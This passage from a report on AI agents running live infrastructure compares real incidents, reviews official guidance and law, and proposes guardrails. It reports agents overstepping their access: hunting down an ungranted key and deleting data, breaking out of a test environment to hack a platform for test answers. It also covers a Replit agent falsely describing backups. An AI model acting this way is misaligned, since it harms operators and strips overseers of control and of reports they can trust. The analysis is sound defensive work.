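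Another system, which checked the health of machines, tested new ones before their network settings had arrived. It marked them as faulty and removed them, then put them back when a later test passed. This also took working capacity out of service until engineers switched off part of the automation. AWS's support site had a fallback for when its account-checking system didn't respond, but during the outage that system returned wrong results, and the site blocked legitimate customers. Guardrails need to handle checks that return wrong results as well as checks that crash.

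These failures share several weaknesses with the agent incidents. At Facebook, as in the July 2026 case, a command meant to gather information destroyed what it was examining. A single command could affect everything, and recovery was harder because it depended on the systems that had failed. Constellation Research's *AWS delivers outage post mortem* similarly concludes that automation caused the AWS outage and made recovery harder.

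Facebook's and AWS's programs reached the harmful commands by following fixed procedures, while the PocketOS agent put together a new one, which included searching for a key that nobody had given it. Engineers can look for timing errors in a fixed program. With an agent, they can't list every procedure it might invent, but they can limit which keys it is able to find.

### Which guardrails would have stopped them

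| Incident | Time to harm | What would have stopped the command | What would have limited the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Not reported | Read-only access to live data | Recovery steps that staff had practised |
| Kiro | Not reported | No permission to delete live resources | Building the replacement before removing the original |
| PocketOS | 9 seconds | A token valid only for web addresses | A 48-hour delay on every route |
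| July 2026 | About 10 minutes into the session | Access to a test database only | A complete backup outside the agent's reach |
| Facebook | "Very fast" | A cap on how many links one command can disconnect | An emergency network that didn't fail with the backbone |
| DynamoDB | Immediate | A rule against deleting the plan in force | A cap on how much capacity automation can remove |

Narrow credentials would have stopped all four agent incidents with little effort. Rollback would have helped more in some incidents than in others. Railway's deletion delay applies to whole volumes, so a similar delay would not have saved the tables in the July case, which were deleted from a database that was still running.

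The restrictions in the table are easy to choose in hindsight, once the harmful command is known, and some of these agents would have needed wider access to do other parts of their work. An operator can use the cases more fairly by replaying each type of mistake on a test system and counting how many its current guardrails fail to stop.

### Power, water, transport and telecom

None of the four agent incidents affected a power grid, a water system or a telecom network, and none of the published examples in *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a study by the data-security company Cyera, come from those sectors. The closest leads are the study's mentions of robotaxis that froze in large numbers and stranded passengers, and of navigation failures that sent vehicles into hazards. The study gives no dates, operators or causes for these, so it is impossible to say which guardrail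 was missing.

A lack of published cases in a sector would be weak evidence of safety. Suppose 20 grid companies each let an agent switch equipment for a year, and nobody reports a severe error. If every such error became public, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.15 severe errors per company per year, or about one every seven years. If only one in five became public, the bound would be 0.75 a year. Both bounds are far above a ceiling of one severe error per company every 100 years, even if the companies' errors are independent.

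Few cases are also to be expected because most reported uses of AI in grid control rooms are still only advisory. When software does cause a wrong switching action, an investigator may record it as an operator's mistake or an equipment fault without mentioning the software. Reporting rules, where they exist, may not require disclosure of AI involvement. The absence of public incidents could therefore mean that the industry is using agents safely or that it has barely begun to use them.

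### What a count of incidents leaves out

Halamish and Tokarev made one of the larger attempts to count such incidents. They gathered 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, drawing on incident databases, the security press and online discussions. They used Claude to clean and sort the records and then reviewed the results by hand. They were left with 344 cases relevant to businesses, including 188 in which an AI system caused direct harm without an outside attacker.

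The study's three categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, which add up to 218 and don't match its overall count. Some cases may belong to more than one category, but the study doesn't explain the difference. Three of the incidents involve bills of exactly $47,000 from agents stuck in a loop, which suggests that one story may have been counted more than once. In another incident, a misconfigured database exposed a customer-service chatbot's records, which is not obviously an action by an agent.

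Even a perfect count would not give an error rate, because nobody knows how many actions the agents took. The 188 incidents would mean a rate of about one in 53,000 if the agents took 10 million actions that could have caused such harm, or about one in 5.3 million if they took a billion. The number of actions has certainly changed over time. The study found only 27 cases between January and November 2025 and a steep rise from December. Halamish and Tokarev give wider use of coding agents as an explanation, and either that or greater press interest could produce the rise even if each action had become safer.

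Some incidents are more likely to be recorded than others. A deleted database is dramatic and easy to recognise, and deletions are the largest group in the study, with 65 cases. A slightly wrong pressure setting that wears out a pump may never be traced to an agent. Several examples come from the public page where users report problems with Claude Code, so products without such a page may look safer than they are. Large companies can also keep failures private more easily than a lone developer who asks for help online. In *Poll*, Sutter describes regularly hearing reports from different companies and industries of agents unexpectedly deleting production data.

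Commercial interests also influence the count. Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) shows that the company was launching a product for this problem that year, and a vendor has little reason to search hard for duplicates. This doesn't make its cases false, and the true total may well be higher because of under-reporting.

Public incident databases are better for finding kinds of mistake to test than for estimating how common they are. The AI Incident Database lists three reports for the July 2026 case, but they are the original Reddit post and two articles about the same event, so they aren't three independent confirmations. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agents Cause Data Breaches and Accelerate Cyberattacks* (2026) combines several developments in one entry, with a summary that the site labels as AI-generated, so the number of entries there doesn't match the number of separate failures.

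### Hochstein's warning about AI operators

Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software reliability, expects agents to cause a new kind of incident (*Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, 2026). Hochstein was responding to a proposal that agents handle alarms first and call a person only when stuck.

Hochstein argues that a controller that can handle many different situations has to be complex, and that the more complex it is, the harder it is for people to predict. This causes little trouble while things go well, but eventually a fault will be too difficult for the agents. Hochstein worries that they will not recognise this and call someone, and will instead try repairs that make matters worse. People would then join late and face the original fault, the effects of the failed repairs and agents that are still making changes.

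Hochstein also argues that agents pursue ordinary goals in ways that a colleague would not. The example is a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The models were looking for the answers to a test, according to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026).

The four agent incidents support this second point. Few engineers would respond to a credential error in a test system by searching unrelated files for another key and deleting a storage volume. If the Financial Times' account is right, Kiro's repair was also out of proportion to the fault.

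These incidents give much less support to the predicted spiral, in which a series of failed repairs deepens the damage. The published accounts of the three database cases attribute the loss to a single command, and none describes such a spiral. Abdelwahab claims that agents tend to keep going after a mistake, but the agent in the July case stopped and reported what it had done. The Replit agent came closer to this pattern, because its false statement about backups could have delayed recovery. TechTarget quotes an engineer, Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, who warns that an agent may build further actions on one wrong decision. This scenario is hypothetical but plausible, because agents in *SREGym* made extra repair attempts after wrong diagnoses.

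The closest match to Hochstein's scenario is the DynamoDB outage, which AWS attributes to ordinary automation. Automated health checks kept removing working machines, and engineers had to switch off the automatic response before the service could recover. Automation that works against its operators is therefore not new, but agents could make the problem harder to handle, because engineers can read a health check's rules and predict what it will do, while an agent may try something different each time.

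Four incidents are too few to show that the spiral is unlikely, especially since none of these agents is known to have been in charge of responding to alarms. The precautions are easy enough to be worth taking anyway. The telecom operator can limit its agent to two repair attempts per fault and have software outside the agent call an engineer after the second. The control that revokes the agent's permissions has to work when the network is down, unlike Facebook's emergency access. Engineers should also practise taking over halfway through a failed repair. Facebook credits its regular drills with helping it restore services safely in 2021, though it had never rehearsed the loss of the whole backbone.

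## What official guidance and law require

Governments have responded to AI on live infrastructure mainly with non-binding guidance, although a company that ignores it may have to explain why after an accident. Binding duties come mostly from general safety and reliability law, which applies whether a person or an AI issues the command, and from a few newer rules about AI.

### Advice for operational technology

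The main guidance for operators of physical equipment covers AI in operational technology (OT) and comes from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC). The US National Security Agency, one of the seven partners, announced it on 3 December 2025 (NSA, 2025).

The agencies' firmest recommendation is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. They reason that AI can hallucinate and may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions on its own. By safety they mean physical safety, so the recommendation plainly covers a model that decides when to stop the flow into a fuel tank, but it covers a telecom agent less clearly. A dropped call does no damage, but people may die if a network can't carry emergency calls.

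The agencies are less strict about other kinds of control. They advise operators to limit how much AI actively controls equipment without a person involved, because of safety concerns and because AI may respond too slowly for some processes. When an AI system changes the control logic itself, they want a person to be able to step in at certain points, such as when a value passes a safety threshold or a different sensor disagrees. If the AI only makes recommendations, the operator can handle them through its existing process for approving changes.

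Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, also argue for bounded autonomy. They point out that AI designed for statistically predictable uncertainty struggles with cascading failures that go beyond its training assumptions. These failures often leave the least time for a person to decide, so a simple automated rule may have to act instead.

The agencies want every process that uses AI to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, and they ask operators to set thresholds for when to do so. This works only if staff can still run the plant without AI. The agencies warn that people lose manual skills when they depend on AI, and suggest training staff to check its output against other evidence, such as vibration, voltage or what they can see and hear.

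They also want operators to ask, before buying anything, whether an established technology would do the job. If AI is the better choice, testing should move from simple simulations to realistic equipment outside production, and only then to the live system. Contracts should let the operator turn AI features off, and suppliers should disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Logs should identify the AI separately from human users and other machines, so an investigator can tell which of them issued a command.

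The agencies prefer designs that push data out of the OT network, so that the AI has no permanent route back in. This suits a model that predicts breakdowns, but an agent that opens breakers needs some inbound route. For such an agent, the closest equivalent is probably a gateway that enforces an allowlist.

### What the operator still has to decide

The guidance sets no maximum rate of severe errors and gives no method for scoring individual actions. Its worked example is an AI system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead but issues no commands. The example's targets are 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, and its only requirement for errors is that false alarms be rare.

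The agencies tell operators to learn how often an AI system gives false positives and false negatives, and to compare the false positives with the base rate of real positives. This is sound advice because most flags are false when dangerous actions are rare. But the agencies let each operator decide what rate is good enough.

The fictional telecom operator could turn the advice into rules like these, using limits from the earlier examples:

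| What the agencies ask for | What the operator has to decide | The telecom operator's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on active control without a person | Which commands need approval | Every change to the core |
| Thresholds for returning to non-AI systems | How many errors, over what period | Approval again after three wrong restarts in any 100 |
| Safe operating bounds | How much may change, and how fast | At most 100 cell changes an hour |
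| Known rates of error | What rate is low enough | Guardrails together miss at most one severe command in 1,800 |

Leaving the numbers out makes sense because a dam and a set of traffic lights need very different limits. But it also lets an operator technically follow the advice while accepting almost any risk. For example, a company could meet the requirement to set a threshold by choosing to return to manual control only after its tenth severe outage.

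The guidance is also based on expert judgement. BP, Cisco and several security companies contributed to it, but the agencies cite no trial showing that plants that followed the advice had fewer accidents. Other evidence supports the advice on simple fallbacks better than the advice on keeping a person in the loop, because the testers in Anthropic's experiment missed most of the dangerous commands.

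### Guidance on agents in 2026

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), NSA and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published advice on AI agents, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. Its central recommendation, as quoted by the AI company TinyFish, is that until evaluation methods and standards mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and plan for this by "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". TinyFish takes this to mean that companies should design for recovery instead of correctness. That goes a little too far for infrastructure, where some errors cause damage that cannot be undone, such as an explosion or the loss of a database with no backup.

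According to *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026), the agencies also recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access to critical systems. The telecom operator could argue that restarting a redundant function is low-risk because an interlock keeps the second copy running, but it could hardly argue that a change to regional routing is. The advice concerns ordinary IT environments, but power station operators have no obvious reason to be less careful.

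In October 2026, NIST (the US standards institute), NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. It sets out ten practices for handling incidents in which an agent goes wrong, covering preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. The title uses "super intelligence" because NIST is adopting the term in its communications under an executive order of 29 September 2026. The document's definition of an agent is broad enough to include the telecom operator's agent.

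The practices are voluntary and mainly for companies that train or test highly capable agents, though the agencies add that they may also apply to organisations that deploy them. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, describes them as the federal government's most detailed advice on securing the isolated environments used for model tests. Several of them transfer easily to live infrastructure:

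- Give an agent only the access its task requires, and state the limits of the task clearly.
- Restrict its network access to an allowlist where possible, and route it through a monitored gateway.
- Decide in advance how to respond to particular scenarios, and let software enforce those responses.
- Assume that agents will often find and exploit configuration mistakes.
- Score the severity of incidents and near-misses, and hold drills.

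The fourth describes the PocketOS case quite well. The agencies also advise against using AI to test a system by attacking it if actions outside the test's scope could harm critical systems. An operator should therefore run such tests on a replica.

The document centres on the "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Its examples include moving physical equipment without authorisation. The PocketOS incident would probably qualify. But an agent that cuts off 400,000 customers through a core change it had permission to make may not count, because it has broken no policy. The agencies also do not treat an attacker's hidden instructions as the main cause of a control incident. An operator that records only control incidents could therefore miss many severe errors, so it also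 needs to count errors by the harm they cause. The agencies leave a common scale for scoring severity to future work.

In April 2026, Sheh and Stanley (2026) announced in *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* that the US agency NIST would write a version of its general AI risk framework for critical infrastructure. Their list of suitable systems includes robots with redundant safety systems and predictable fail-safe controllers, and agents that respond to cyberattacks within tested guardrails. The note describes a planned scope and contains no requirements. According to NIST's *AI RMF Profile on Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure*, the agency is asking operators for practical problems and gaps in existing advice, and is recruiting a group to comment. The lack of per-action limits would be a useful gap to raise.

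### When the EU's AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places its heaviest duties on AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These include AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity.

The Act's difficult term is "safety component", which it defines as a component that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. For critical infrastructure, the preamble describes safety components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but aren't necessary for the infrastructure to function. Its examples are systems for monitoring water pressure and for controlling fire alarms in cloud computing centres. It excludes components used only for cybersecurity.

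On this reading, a screening model that blocks dangerous commands to a pump could be high-risk, while an agent that adjusts antennas to improve download speeds probably isn't. The law may therefore set stricter requirements for a guardrail than for the agent it checks. An agent that runs the pump is harder to classify, because its failure could endanger people but it is part of how the plant works, not a separate protection. An operator of such an agent would be wise to prepare for the high-risk duties, since adding logs and stop controls later is likely to cost more.

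The Act requires the supplier of a high-risk system to manage its risks throughout the system's life, including by identifying foreseeable dangers, reducing them and judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The supplier must also test the system against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" set beforehand. This requirement comes closer to a risk ceiling than anything in the December 2025 guidance, but the supplier chooses the thresholds and may know little about how much harm an error would cause on a particular network.

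The supplier must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override it and bring it to a safe stop. The operator must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. The Act doesn't require a person to approve every command, so an agent that acts on its own within fixed limits could comply. A stop button alone would be a poor way to meet the duty, because people may press it too late.

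The Act also requires reports of serious incidents, with a two-day deadline for a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. The word "irreversible" could exclude many disruptions, even one like the Rogers outage of 2022, because service came back.

Under the Act as adopted, these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, with a latest start date of 2 December 2027 for the category that includes critical infrastructure. Operators should check the current amended text for their deadline, because many older summaries give only the original date.

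### Grid, nuclear and utility regulators

Older sector rules can restrict an AI system without mentioning AI. NERC, the North American grid reliability body, writes standards that are legally enforceable in the United States once the federal energy regulator approves them. The standards require transmission operators to staff their real-time control positions with certified people. A company that lets an agent switch transmission lines must still meet that requirement and keep the grid within safe limits. But a certified person doesn't necessarily read every command, so the staffing rule doesn't guarantee that the agent's error rate is low.

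Nuclear rules are stricter. The United States has long allowed only licensed operators to manipulate the controls that directly affect a reactor's power. A language model can't hold such a licence, so a company would at least need the regulator's agreement before letting a model move control rods. The British cap on the reliability claimed for nuclear software, which Littlewood and Strigini cited, is a rare example of an official number for software, and it suggests that regulators can set numerical limits where they consider the danger great enough.

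On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electricity, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations by 16 November. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that they must also disclose their AI policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with commonly accepted governance frameworks. The commission's concerns include hallucinations, configuration errors, cyberattacks and brittle behaviour. The disclosure requirement is binding, but it doesn't limit what an AI system may do.

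The commission's definition of AI includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals set by people, so a demand forecast and an agent that opens breakers would each be one entry in the inventory. The uses Utility Dive describes, such as predicting outages and analysing drone images of trees near power lines, mostly inform people's decisions. The inventory would be more useful for assessing severe errors if each entry also gave the system's permission stage and the number of commands it had issued, a figure missing from public incident reports.

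### Whether new rules are needed

Pendleton and colleagues argue for reducing the risks of AI now, before it is so deeply embedded that changes become impractical. They believe investment in AI is strong enough to cover the cost. Utilities gradually connected their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to repeat this pattern with more at stake, partly because it will gradually displace workers and leave fewer chances for people to intervene. Their recommendations, addressed to federal and state governments as well as companies, apply established practices for reducing the risks of new technology.

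The argument from cost is convincing for physical design, but less so for settings. A water company that removes its manual valves and dismisses the people who operated them can't easily restore either, whereas an operator can tighten a cap on changes per hour in an afternoon. Early rules would therefore do the most good by protecting the equipment and staff needed to run a system without AI.

Pendleton and colleagues acknowledge that the United States has strong resistance to regulation and a strong wish to preserve its technological lead. There are also practical arguments against new rules. Existing law holds a grid company responsible for supplying power reliably, so a separate rule for AI may add paperwork without adding safety. Detailed rules can become outdated quickly, and NIST, NSA and CISA expect new technology to keep changing how companies carry out the agencies' ten practices.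 A rule can also lock in a weak safeguard. If a law had required human approval for every command, companies might have spent their money on reviewers instead of fixed limits.

These are good reasons to avoid prescribing particular controls, but they are less persuasive against requiring disclosure. A duty to maintain the power supply penalises a company only after an outage. An agent that causes a severe error once every ten years on average could run for several years before anyone noticed that it exceeded a limit of one every 100 years. Near-misses and blocked commands would give an earlier warning, but companies have little reason to publish them voluntarily.

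*The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published by the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, on 17 November 2026, makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration after four roundtables with nearly 70 participants. It focuses mainly on attackers who use AI to find weaknesses in industrial equipment, but one of its three areas of recommendations is making AI-enabled cyber defences possible in OT. A defensive AI that can disconnect a controller also acts on live infrastructure. Le and Stadler's agent, which rebooted plant equipment to shut out intruders, shows that defensive systems need the same limits as other AI systems that act on such infrastructure.
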